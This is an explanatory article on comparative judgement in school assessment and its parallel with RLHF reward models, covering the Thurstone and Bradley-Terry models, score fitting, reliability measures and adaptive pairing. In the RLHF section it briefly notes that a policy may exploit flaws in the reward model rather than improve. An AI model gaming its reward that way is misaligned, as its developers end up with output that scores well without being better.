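# Training AI reward models on pooled pairwise judgments from experts

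## How teachers' comparisons and AI reward models came to use the same method

Comparative judgement (CJ) is a method of assessment in which people compare two pieces of work at a time and decide which is better. A statistical model then turns many such decisions into a score for every piece. Schools and exam boards use CJ mostly for work that is hard to mark, such as essays. AI companies use a closely related method. They ask people to choose between two answers from an AI system, then use those choices to train a reward model, a second AI model whose scores are meant to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the AI system to produce answers that score highly. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

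Both fields usually rely on the same equation, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. A comparative judgement (CJ) session scores a fixed set of student work, all of which teachers have looked at, but a reward model must score texts that no judge has seen, including texts that another AI model produces because they score well.

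### A session of comparative judgement

Suppose a school wants to score 100 essays by its eleven-year-olds. Staff remove the names, scan the essays and upload them to a website. In the CJ literature, anything a student hands in, such as an essay, drawing or video, is called a script. The teachers who judge the scripts are called the panel. Each teacher logs in, sees two scripts side by side and clicks on the better one.

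The teachers get one short question instead of a mark scheme, the written criteria normally used to mark a single script. *Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023), a guide for researchers, lists examples from earlier studies. Judges of pupils' essays answered the question "The better writing?", and judges of undergraduates' answers about statistics chose the script that showed the best conceptual understanding. Judges usually need no training.

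After each click the website shows another pair. The simplest method is to pick pairs at random, without repeating any pair and with every script appearing equally often. Some systems use adaptive pairing, which uses earlier results to choose the next pair. It usually matches scripts with similar scores, because a close comparison gives more information than one with a predictable result. Jones and Davies advise random pairs, since adaptive pairing can make the results look more reliable than they are.

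A hundred scripts make 4,950 possible pairs, but the panel doesn't need to judge most of them. A common guideline is to collect ten times as many comparisons as there are scripts, which is 1,000 here. Each comparison involves two scripts, so each script appears 20 times. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) reports that No More Marking, the company behind the largest CJ platform, asks schools for this number. Other researchers' suggestions range from 10 to 34 appearances per script. On a panel of ten teachers, each would make 100 of the 1,000 comparisons.

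Although one teacher could make all the comparisons, schools use a panel because experts value different things in an essay. One looks for an answer to the question, another for coverage or a well-built argument. Pooling their decisions gives a scale that reflects the group.

The software then finds the set of scores that makes the recorded decisions most likely. A script's score depends on how many comparisons it won and how strong the scripts it was compared with were. Scores are measured in logits, and a script that scores one logit higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons between them. In an invented example from Jones and Davies, student A scores 1.65 and student B scores −0.72, so judges should prefer A's work 91% of the time. Student C scores 1.54, so judges should prefer A's work to C's only 53% of the time. Each score also has a standard error, which shrinks as judges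 make more decisions about the script.

### The same steps in training an AI

RLHF begins with a prompt and two answers to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real example in which someone asked two AI models who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which is a pairwise judgment of the same kind as a teacher's click.

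*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used such choices to build a product, InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers, which OpenAI used to give its existing language model, GPT-3, a first round of training. They then ranked several outputs for the same prompt from best to worst, which gave a winner for every pair of outputs. This ranking stage used about 33,000 prompts.

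Developers then train the reward model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard design, in which developers take a language model and add a small component that outputs a single number. During training, the model scores both the answer people chose and the one they rejected, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. Over thousands of pairs, the parameters come to reflect whatever features of the text tend to go with being chosen.

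Finally, the AI model that will talk to users, called the policy, trains on the reward model's scores. At OpenAI, the policy answered about 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm shifted the policy towards answers like those with high scores. Liu and colleagues explain that developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the policy may otherwise exploit flaws in the reward model instead of improving. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the recorded choices.

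Judges preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. But Ouyang and colleagues claim only that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers, not to human values in general.

In a CJ session, each script collects 20 decisions of its own. An AI answer is compared with only a few others, all responses to the same prompt, and the reward model pools these judgments across thousands of unrelated prompts. Liu and colleagues explain that ordinary ranking models estimate one number for each item in a fixed collection, while RLHF has to estimate a function that covers every possible prompt and answer. The school equivalent would be a machine that learned from last year's comparisons and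 then graded this year's essays without a teacher, while the pupils rewrote their work thousands of times to raise their grades. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers fit the reward model to predict comparisons but then use it to train a policy, and that a model that predicts comparisons well may still lead to a worse policy.

### From handwriting scales to chatbots

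The psychologist Louis Thurstone supplied the theory in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927. He started from the fact that the same person, shown the same two handwriting samples on different days, may pick a different winner. He used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the samples are in perceived quality. If one sample wins 55% of the time, the two must be close, and if it wins 99% of the time, they must be far apart. Educational researchers had already built scales for handwriting and English composition from such comparisons, and Thurstone showed what their arithmetic assumed. He also saw that the calculations were almost prohibitive for a large set of specimens, and that pooling different people's judgements was safe only if the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features.

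*Comparative Judgement* (2023), a briefing by the English exam board AQA, illustrates the idea with height. Few people can guess a stranger's height correctly, but almost everyone can tell which of two strangers is taller.

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model that both fields now use. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had developed it in 1929. Hamilton and Tawn suggest that it became popular in comparative judgement because it is a form of the Rasch model, which educational researchers already used to analyse tests.

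Exam boards in England first used the method to compare exams rather than students. By the 1990s they were asking senior examiners to compare scripts from different years or different boards, to find out whether an A in one was equal to an A in the other. After a decade of these studies, Alastair Pollitt, a researcher at the Cambridge exam board, argued in *Let's stop marking exams* (2004) that comparison should replace marking altogether.

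Pollitt argued that universities and employers want a judgement of the overall quality of a student's work, which markers never make. They make many small judgements and add up the marks. The total can fail to reflect the quality of the whole. When examiners meet to set the boundary for an A, they find some scripts on the proposed total that do not deserve one, and some below it that do. Pollitt also thought that marking damages the exams. Hundreds of markers can agree only if the questions are small and predictable, so exam writers give up questions they would have liked to ask. Loughborough University's *Getting it right*, an account of its own CJ research, reports this effect in school mathematics, where the pressure to mark thousands of scripts quickly had produced exam papers made almost entirely of short questions.

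Pollitt argues that an examiner who tries to give a script one overall mark compares it with other scripts he or she remembers, and every examiner remembers different ones. It is better to put two real scripts side by side. A harsh examiner and a lenient one should then pick the same winner, because each examiner's severity applies to both scripts and cancels out.

Until then, boards had used paper scripts and could not post the same one to ten people between the exam and results day. Scanning would solve that problem, but cost would remain an obstacle. Pollitt estimated that the money spent on marking would pay for about 10 comparisons per script, while 25 would always be safe, and suggested filling the gap with teachers' rankings of their own students or with scores from automatic marking software. Pollitt (2012) later added, in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, that marking is itself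 little more than two centuries old and that universities introduced it largely to cope with growing numbers of graduates.

Schools took up the idea faster than exam boards did. No More Marking's *8 years of maintaining standards in Primary Writing in England & Wales* describes a 2016 pilot with five schools and 256 pupils. Teachers at the time complained that the official assessment of writing rewarded mechanical features and that some areas applied it more harshly than others. *A comparative judgement approach to the large-scale assessment of primary writing* (Wheadon, Barmby and colleagues, 2020) reports on the writing of 55,599 pupils in 2017–2018. The system used anchoring, a check that stopped teachers from inflating their own pupils' scores. No More Marking says in *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* that it has assessed nearly 3 million pieces of writing since 2017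 and now lets schools use AI for part of the judging.

Exam boards have been slower to trust CJ with grades. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 out of 1 when 23 teachers and examiners judged 564 geography essays, but it used adaptive pairing, which can inflate reliability figures. AQA uses CJ to check grade boundaries but does not consider it a workable replacement for exam marking. Many people have to read each script, which is expensive, and a student who wants to appeal has no marks to dispute.

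AI researchers came to comparisons separately. By 2011 they were running small experiments in training software agents on human preferences, and in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the approach work with large neural networks. They wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody could write a good scoring rule, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. People can recognise a good backflip even if they can't define or demonstrate one. So contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. About an hour of this was enough to train the robot to do a backflip. The researchers chose comparisons over numerical scores partly because people found them easier in some domains, and Thurstone's followers say much the same about essays. The paper's review of related work covers earlier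 machine-learning experiments but not school assessment. Both fields use the Bradley-Terry model, but there is little sign that researchers in either field learned from the other.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) then applied the method to language. Researchers showed people pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model to predict which summary they would choose, and used that model to train a policy that wrote summaries. Two years later, InstructGPT extended the method to a wide range of instructions.

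### Reliability and validity

Two terms from educational assessment are useful in both fields. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated, for instance with a different panel. Validity is how well the scores reflect the quality they are meant to measure.

If a school scored essays by counting the words, two people who counted the same essay would get the same number, so the reliability would be close to perfect. But the scores would be a poor measure of writing, and any pupil who worked out the rule would pad their essays. Panels of teachers can fail in a similar way. Pollitt worried that handwriting might sway judges, and if it sways all of them in the same direction, they will agree with one another but misjudge the writing.

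Reliability is much easier to check than validity, since a researcher can split a panel of judges in half and compare the two sets of scores. Evidence of validity has to come from outside the judging session. Jones and Davies describe a study that compared CJ scores for written mathematics answers with the students' grades in other work. Mathematics grades predicted the scores but English grades did not, which suggests that the judges were rewarding the mathematics rather than the prose.

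These ideas raise three questions about reward models. The first is whether pooling gives a stable scale, so that another panel of equally qualified judges would put the same items in roughly the same places. The second is whether the scale measures the right quality, or something like length or neatness that happens to please judges. The third is whether the scale still works when a reward model extends it to new texts and a policy trains to raise the score. Research on CJ covers the first two questions a good deal but the third much less, because a script does not change while teachers are judging it.

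## How comparisons become scores: the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models

A comparative judgement session produces a list of the winner and loser of each comparison. Thurstone turned such a list into scores by assuming that the impression a script makes varies from one reading to the next. The Bradley-Terry model gives almost the same scores with easier arithmetic.

A small invented example shows how both models work. A panel compares three scripts, A, B and C, ten times per pair. A beats B 7–3, B beats C 7–3, and A beats C 8–2.

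### Thurstone's model

Thurstone supposed that each time a judge reads a script, they form an impression of its quality that falls at some point on a mental scale. Over many fresh readings, these impressions would form a normal, bell-shaped curve. The centre of the curve is the script's score, S, and the standard deviation, σ, measures how much the impressions vary. When a judge compares two scripts, they choose the one that gives the higher impression on that occasion.

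The difference between the two impressions also follows a normal curve. Its mean is SA − SB and its variance is σA² + σB² − 2rσAσB, where r is the correlation between the impressions. Script A wins whenever the difference is above zero, so

P(A beats B) = Φ( (SA − SB) / √(σA² + σB² − 2rσAσB) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. This formula is Thurstone's law of comparative judgment. Researchers use it in reverse, to estimate the distance between the scores from the share of comparisons that A won.

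In this form the law has too many unknowns to solve, because each new pair brings one new percentage but also a new correlation. Thurstone therefore set out five versions, which he called cases, with stronger and stronger assumptions. Exam boards have usually worked with the simplest, Case V, as Bramley reports in *Paired Comparison Methods* (2007), a review of their studies. Case V sets every correlation to zero and gives every script the same σ. If σ is the unit of measurement, the formula shrinks to

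SA − SB = 1.414 × z

where z is the number of standard deviations that matches A's win rate. A win rate of 70% gives a z of 0.52, which puts A about 0.74 units above B.

Thurstone gave reasons for ignoring the correlation between a judge's impressions of two scripts. A judge in a generous mood thinks better of both scripts, so the impressions rise together. A very good script can also make the other look worse, which moves the impressions in opposite directions. He thought this contrast effect was slight for complex work such as handwriting and children's drawings, and he assumed the correlation was zero.

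The assumption of equal variation is harder to defend. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling", although Bramley notes that he seems to have used it more than any other case. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, in which impressions of B vary one and a half times as much as impressions of A, and impressions of C vary one and a half times as much as impressions of B. B beats A 71% of the time, and C beats B equally often. Case V would make the two gaps equal, but the gap between B and C is one and a half times as wide as the gap between A and B. The Bradley-Terry model has the same weakness, since it also assumes that impressions of every script vary equally.

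### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model swaps the normal curve for a logistic one. If θi and θj are the scores of two items, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj)))

Two items with equal scores should each win half of their comparisons with each other. The formula doesn't allow draws. Bramley reports that organisers of exam-board studies sometimes told examiners to toss a coin if they could not tell which of two scripts was better. This fits the model reasonably well, because it gives each script an equal chance of winning.

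The same formula is simpler in terms of odds. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds (the "logit", short for "log odds unit") that one item beats the other. Adding score differences therefore multiplies the odds. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 6-to-1 favourite over C.

Andrich noted in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* (1978) that the predictions of Thurstone's curve and the logistic curve differ by less than one percentage point everywhere once they are on the same scale. The conversion factor is about 1.7, so the Thurstone column below divides each gap by 1.7 before applying the normal curve.

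| Lead in logits | Chance of winning, Bradley-Terry | Chance of winning, Thurstone rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 61.6% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.1% |

The two models' predictions differ most, in relative terms, for upsets. When one script leads by four logits, the weaker script is about twice as likely to win under Bradley-Terry as under Thurstone. A panel would have to judge hundreds of very uneven pairs to find out which prediction was right, and nobody runs a session that way. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report that in practice the fitted models are usually very similar.

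Each model can be derived from a psychological story in which reading a script produces many small stimuli. If the judge's overall impression is the average of these stimuli, impressions follow a normal curve, which gives Thurstone's model. If the impression is the strongest single stimulus, impressions typically follow a lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution. The difference between two such impressions is exactly logistic, which gives the Bradley-Terry model. The choice between the models therefore doesn't depend on firm knowledge of how people read.

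Reward models need a slightly different explanation of why judgments vary, because an annotator usually sees a pair of AI answers only once. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain that developers implicitly assume each answer has one fixed value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to that value and then reliably picks the answer with the higher total. The randomness comes from which annotator sees the pair. The formula is the same, but its noise now represents disagreement between people rather than the inconsistency within one person that Thurstone began with.

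### Fitting the scores

For any trial set of scores, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability for each decision, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood. In the example, the comparisons of A and B contribute

P(A beats B)⁷ × P(B beats A)³

and the other two pairs contribute similar terms. The fitted scores are those that make the whole product as large as possible.

At that maximum, every script's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, a condition that Hamilton and Tawn write as an equation for each script. A won 15 of its 20 comparisons, B won 10 and C won 5. B therefore sits in the middle, and A and C lie at equal distances, d, above and below it. The distance has to satisfy

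10 × P(lead of d) + 10 × P(lead of 2d) = 15

The solution is d of about 0.76, so the scores are 0.76 for A, 0 for B and −0.76 for C. The model predicts that A beats B 68% of the time and beats C 82% of the time. That is 6.8 and 8.2 wins out of ten, which add up to the required 15.

The panel's own figures were 70% and 80%. The fitted scores are a compromise because no set of scores could reproduce both figures exactly. Two steps with odds of 7 to 3 multiply to odds of 49 to 9, which would give A an 84% chance against C. Thurstone's Case V, fitted by averaging the z values, also predicts 68% and 82%.

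With hundreds of scripts, the software calculates the scores by repeated approximation. In the method Zermelo published in 1929, every script starts with a strength of 1, where strength is the exponential of the score. For each comparison a script was in, the software divides 1 by the combined strength of the two scripts, then adds up the results. It divides the script's number of wins by that total to get a new strength, and repeats the process for all scripts until the strengths settle. In the example, the first pass gives strengths of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. A's final strength is 2.13 times B's, so A's score is higher by the logarithm of 2.13, which is 0.76. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method converges slowly and that a 2023 alternative is often much faster.

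AI judges often report a probability, such as 70% for A, rather than just a winner. *Who can we trust?* (2026) distinguishes a "hard" Bradley-Terry fit, which uses wins and losses, from a "soft" one, which uses the probabilities. The model requires the chance that A beats B and the chance that B beats A to add up to 100%. The probabilities from AI judges may not add up this way, so the researchers apply a correction that makes them symmetrical before fitting the model.

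### What the scores depend on

Each win for A contributes a factor of exp(θA) to the likelihood, whichever script A beat. The rest of the formula depends only on which pairs the panel compared and how often. So if the list of pairs is fixed, the scripts' win totals contain all the information in the data about their scores. Suppose the panel had split A and B 5–5, split B and C 5–5, and preferred A to C 10–0. The totals would still be 15, 10 and 5, and the fitted scores would be the same. Hamilton and Tawn point out that Bradley-Terry is the only model of its kind with this property.

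This means that a win over a strong script counts for no more than a win over a weak one. Opponents' strength still affects the score, because a script that met strong opponents would be expected to win less often, so the same number of wins implies a higher score. The pattern of wins, which the totals leave out, is still useful for checking the model. For example, a record of 5–5, 5–5 and 10–0 is a poor match for predictions of 68%, 68% and 82%.

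Only differences between scores affect the predictions. Adding 100 to all three scores would leave every probability the same, so the software has to fix a zero point, usually by making the scores average zero. A score of 0.76 therefore doesn't mean that A is well written, since three dreadful essays could produce the same scores as three excellent ones. The unit also depends on how consistent the judges are. If their impressions varied half as much, the same essays would be twice as many logits apart.

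The scores also need a shared zero point. If a panel never compared any essay from one class with any from another, each class would have its own zero and nobody could say which class wrote better. Fang and colleagues state the general condition that a chain of comparisons must connect every item to every other. AI answers to different prompts usually don't meet this condition, because annotators compare answers to the same prompt. A reward model can connect answers to different prompts only through features their texts share.

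Thirty decisions leave the scores quite uncertain. By the standard formula, A's lead of 0.76 over B has a standard error of about 0.57, so their true order could easily be the reverse. A's lead of 1.51 over C is more secure, with a standard error of about 0.62.

### When a script wins every comparison

Suppose that A beats both B and C 10–0, while B and C split their comparisons 5–5. To match A's record, the model would have to give A a 100% chance of winning each comparison, which no finite score can do. Each increase in A's score makes the record a little more probable, so the fitted score grows without limit. Bramley notes that the data contain no information about whether a script like A is just off the top of the scale or a long way off. If a script loses every comparison, its fitted score falls without limit.

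A group of items can cause the same problem. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 theorem that all the scores are finite only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. If a handful of essays never lost to any of the rest, their lead over the rest would be infinite, even if each had lost to another essay in the handful.

Real judging sessions regularly include items that win every comparison or lose every one. Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed a study in which examiners judged 150 GCSE English essays in random pairs, with about 13 judgments per essay. Eight of the essays had either won all their comparisons or lost them all.

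Most CJ studies deal with this by adding a penalty. The commonest is the ε-adjustment, which replaces a script's number of wins, w, out of m comparisons with

w + ε(1 − 2w/m)

R Documentation's *Extended Bradley-Terry Model* gives 0.3 as the default value of ε in the function that No More Marking uses. An online tutorial, *Comparative Judgement Practical*, uses the same setting. A script with 20 wins out of 20 then counts as having 19.7, one with none counts as having 0.3, and one with 10 stays at 10. In the original example, A's 15 wins become 14.85 and its score falls only from 0.76 to 0.73. An unbeaten script's score depends much more on the choice of ε. In the version where A wins everything, its lead over B and C is 4.2 logits with an ε of 0.3 and would be 5.3 with an ε of 0.1.

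One alternative penalty adds an imaginary script of average quality and gives every real script a small, equal number of wins and losses against it. Another counts every script as having beaten every other a small fraction of a time. Hamilton and Tawn applied four penalties to the randomly paired essays, and the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 1.15 to 1.56 logits, depending on the penalty and its setting. All four worked well in simulations with random pairs, but adaptive pairing can leave a large bias that the usual penalty does not remove. Hamilton and Tawn complain that CJ researchers often fail to report which penalty they used, if any. This makes it risky to compare the spread of scores across studies.

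### The link with the Rasch model

In the Rasch model of test results, the chance that a student answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

This model becomes Bradley-Terry when two scripts replace the student and the question. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) sets out both formulas and explains that comparing two scripts is mathematically equivalent to a student attempting a question. Each script acts as a question for the other, with a difficulty equal to its own score.

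Hamilton and colleagues also derive the Bradley-Terry model by considering two students who attempt the same question. If exactly one of them gets it right, the odds that it was student A rather than student B are exp(θA − δ) to exp(θB − δ), where θA and θB are the students' abilities and δ is the question's difficulty. The difficulty cancels, so the odds are exp(θA − θB) however hard the question is.

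Pollitt's argument that a judge's severity cancels out relies on the same algebra. If a severe judge's impression of every script is lower by some amount F, then F drops out of the difference between two scripts, (SA − F) − (SB − F), as Andrich showed, however much severity varies across the panel. Andrich also warns that a different population of judges might still produce a different scale, so researchers still have to describe who the judges were.

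The Rasch tradition also supplied a way to check how well the model fits the judgments. For each decision, an analyst subtracts the predicted probability from the result, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The difference is called the residual. If the model gives A a 0.82 probability of beating C but a judge prefers C, the residual for A is 0 − 0.82 = −0.82. One unexpected result means little, so analysts combine the residuals for each judge, script or group of judges to see where unexpected results are concentrated, as Bramley explains.

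### What the model assumes, and how it fails

The model gives each script a single number, so it assumes that quality has one dimension. But an essay with original ideas and terrible spelling might beat some of the best scripts and lose to some of the worst, depending on what the judge noticed. Its score would be in the middle and its residuals would be large. Exam boards have tried to avoid this problem by choosing scripts with even marks across questions, and Bramley cites research in which examiners judged balanced and unbalanced scripts differently. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Comparative Judgement*, Gray, Rahat and colleagues (2025) suggest asking judges to compare scripts on each criterion separately, then combining the rankings with known weights. This requires more decisions from the judges, and the school has to set the weights in advance.

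The model also treats judges as interchangeable. A judge's severity cancels out in a comparison, but carelessness and differences in taste do not. If one judge in five clicked at random, a script that ought to win 82% of its comparisons would win only about 76%, and all the scores would bunch together. A bad enough judge is easy to spot. In one of the sessions that Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed, the original researchers had already removed an examiner who agreed poorly with the others and took an average of one second per decision. A judge with a different idea of good writing also makes many unexpected decisions, but removing that judge may mean discarding a legitimate view. If the panel splits into two groups of similar size, the scores are a compromise that matches neither group's view.

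Statisticians have extended the model to allow for groups of people with different preferences. But *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) points out these extensions assume that every comparison is equally reliable. Its own model estimates a separate reliability for each AI judge, so an erratic judge has less influence on the ranking.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the decisions are independent. Bramley finds independence implausible for exam scripts, because judges are likely to remember a script they have already read, and *The reliabilities of three potential methods of capturing expert judgement* raises the same objection. An examiner who disliked an essay the first time may repeat the verdict, so ten decisions about that essay contain less evidence than ten fresh readings would. Dependence between decisions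 is hard to detect from the scores. If someone entered every decision twice, the scores would not change, but the reported standard errors would shrink by 29%.

Some AI preference data come from rankings, so the pairwise comparisons are not independent. An annotator who ranks four answers produces six pairs, and developers may use all six, but a ranking can never contain a contradiction such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Fang and colleagues explain that statisticians can still treat such pairs as independent, although the model is then strictly wrong for the data.

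Contradictions of this kind, called cycles, can arise by chance. With the fitted scores from the example, a panel that judged each pair once would produce a cycle about 17% of the time. But the model rules out cycles in the underlying probabilities. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Suppose that A beats B 7–3, B beats C 7–3 and C beats A 7–3, perhaps because judges notice content in one pair, structure in another and spelling in the third. Every script has 10 wins, so all three get a score of zero and the model predicts an even contest in every pair. The scores suggest that the scripts are equally good, even though the panel had a clear preference in every pair.

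Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Fang and colleagues cite recent work arguing that the strict rule can fail in real data, and that it is safer to assume only that A beats C at least half the time. Gray and colleagues avoid the assumption by estimating a separate probability for each pair and ranking the scripts from those probabilities. For 100 scripts, that means estimating 4,950 probabilities instead of 100 scores, and a school that collects 1,000 decisions will have no direct evidence about most of the pairs.

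## How reliable a pooled ranking is, and how the figure can mislead

The Bradley-Terry model can score every script even if the judges click at random. A school that ranks essays this way therefore needs to know how much of the spread in scores comes from real differences in the writing rather than luck. Most CJ studies report one number for this, the scale separation reliability (SSR). It works fairly well when the software pairs scripts at random. When the software chooses pairs based on earlier results, SSR can be high even if the ranking is worthless.

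### Scale separation reliability

SSR is the estimated share of the variation in the fitted scores that is not estimation error:

SSR = (variance of fitted scores − mean squared standard error) / variance of fitted scores

Suppose the fitted scores have a variance of 2.0 and their squared standard errors average 0.5. SSR is then (2.0 − 0.5) / 2.0, or 0.75. The numerator, 1.5, is an estimate of the variance of the true scores, which are the scores the scripts would get if the panel made an unlimited number of comparisons. Researchers usually treat an SSR above 0.7 as acceptable and one above 0.9 as very high.

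The figure applies only to a panel's work on one set of scripts. If the same teachers judged a class whose essays were very similar, the true variance might fall to 0.5 while the error stayed at 0.5. SSR would then drop to 0.50, even though the teachers were judging as carefully as before.

CJ researchers borrowed SSR from the Rasch analysis of tests. *Scale Separation Reliability* (Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that nobody seemed to have checked whether SSR means the same thing when applied to comparisons. No More Marking's *Reliability*, a guidance page for researchers, calls SSR "contentious and arguably opaque" and recommends reporting it alongside a measure of agreement between groups of judges.

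### Comparing one panel with another

The most transparent check is to ask two separate panels to judge the same scripts, then correlate their scores. This takes twice as many judges and decisions, so researchers usually calculate split-halves reliability instead. They divide one panel into two random groups, fit scores to each group's decisions and correlate the results. Any single split might be unusual, so they repeat the process, typically 100 or 1,000 times, and report the mean or median correlation.

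Split-halves reliability underestimates the reliability of the whole panel, because each half supplies only half the comparisons. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) reanalysed 101 CJ sessions and tried a standard correction, the Spearman-Brown formula. It turns a correlation of r into 2r / (1 + r), so 0.70 becomes 0.82. The formula is meant for tests made up of separate questions, and its logic doesn't strictly apply to judges, but the corrected figures were closer to SSR than the uncorrected ones.

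A third measure is the squared correlation between the fitted scores and the true ones. It is available only in simulations, where researchers invent true scores for a set of scripts, simulate the judges' decisions and fit the model.

In theory, these measures should agree. If two equally large panels each produce scores with the variances in the example above, the two sets of scores share the true variance of 1.5, and each has its own error variance of 0.5. The correlation between the panels is 1.5 / 2.0, or 0.75, the same as SSR. Each panel's correlation with the true scores is higher, at 0.87, because the true scores contain no error. The square of that correlation is also 0.75.

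This reasoning depends on accurate standard errors. They come from the Bradley-Terry model, which treats judges as interchangeable, and *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* warns that SSR can be too high when judges apply different standards. In one session that Kinnear and colleagues reanalysed, nine novice judges produced an SSR of 0.76 but a split-halves reliability of 0.26, which the Spearman-Brown formula would raise only to 0.41.

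Verhavert and colleagues studied 27 sets of real decisions about essays, job applications, interior designers' mood boards and other work. They split each panel in half in up to 1,000 different ways and compared the SSR of one half with the correlation between the halves. The two figures broadly matched, and the researchers concluded that SSR can stand in for agreement between panels. But they estimated that the figures for a single session could differ by up to about 0.3 in either direction. They considered this difference small, although it could separate an excellent ranking from an unacceptable one.

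They also tested whether SSR reflects correlation with the true scores. They didn't have true scores, so they used the whole panel's scores instead, and the results were inconclusive. The test was also generous, because the whole panel's scores include the decisions of the half being tested.

### How many comparisons a panel needs

Advice on the number of comparisons is easy to misread because some researchers divide the total number of comparisons by the number of scripts, while others count how many times each script appears. The second method gives a figure twice as large because each comparison involves two scripts. The table counts appearances.

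| Aim | Appearances per script | Comparisons for 100 scripts |
|---|---|---|
| An SSR of 0.70 | 10 to 14 | 500 to 700 |
| An SSR of 0.80 | 20 | 1,000 |
| An SSR of 0.90 | 26 to 37 | 1,300 to 1,850 |
| An SSR that is itself an accurate estimate | 41 | 2,050 |

The ranges for 0.70 and 0.90 come from a second meta-analysis by Verhavert's group, which used 49 educational assessments to examine how many appearances real panels had needed to reach a given SSR. Kinnear and colleagues set out to check that meta-analysis.

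The figure of 41 appearances comes from simulations in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, which tested when SSR becomes trustworthy. The criterion was that, in 95% of cases, SSR should be no higher than the true reliability and no more than 0.10 below it. Large sets of scripts that varied widely in quality generally needed fewer appearances, in some cases only 15. The researchers based their advice on a hard case, 20 scripts of similar quality, because a school can't know in advance how much its scripts differ. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 would take 72 appearances, and narrowing it to 0.01 would take more than 200. A ranking may be good long before 41 appearances, but SSR isn't yet a reliable measure of its quality.

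Kinnear and colleagues recommend fewer comparisons but a higher SSR. Of their 101 sessions, 95% had an SSR above 0.70, but only 67% had a split-halves reliability above 0.70. To find a safer threshold, they took the 64 sessions known to have used non-adaptive pairing and calculated SSR for half of each panel. In 32 of the 35 sessions where this SSR was above 0.8, that half's scores correlated above 0.7 with the other half's. They therefore recommend an SSR of at least 0.8, which 20 appearances per script will usually achieve. For an unfamiliar kind of task, they suggest doubling the number of appearances and also reporting split-halves reliability.

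No number of comparisons guarantees a reliable result. Appearances per script explained only 28% of the variation in SSR between the non-adaptive sessions, and doubling them was associated with a rise in SSR of only about 0.02. In three sessions, members of the public compared coffees, ice creams or pizzas. SSR stayed below 0.8 even though each product appeared more than 100 times, perhaps because people like different foods. The sample may also make the method look more reliable than it is. Kinnear and colleagues found 102 eligible papers but could get the original decisions for only 33 of them, plus eight further reports, and careful researchers may be more likely to keep their data.

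### The case for choosing close pairs

Pollitt thought panels could make far fewer comparisons if they skipped those with predictable results. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes a project at Goldsmiths, University of London, that put this into practice. Twenty-eight judges compared 357 portfolios of pupils' design and technology work. They made 3,416 comparisons, fewer than 6% of the possible pairs, so each portfolio appeared about 19 times.

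The software paired the portfolios at random in the first round. For the next three rounds it paired portfolios with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. It then estimated a score for every portfolio, updated the scores after each round and looked for pairs whose scores were about 0.67 logits apart. With that gap, the better portfolio is roughly a 2-to-1 favourite.

The reason for matching similar portfolios is statistical. If one item has a probability p of winning, the information in the comparison is

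p × (1 − p)

The information from a comparison is largest, at 0.25, when each item has an even chance of winning. A 2-to-1 favourite gives 0.22, about 90% of the maximum. If one item has a 95% chance of winning, the information falls below 0.05, so a panel would need more than five such comparisons to learn as much as from one even contest. The project's designers chose 2-to-1 odds as a compromise, since judges find very close pairs hard to separate.

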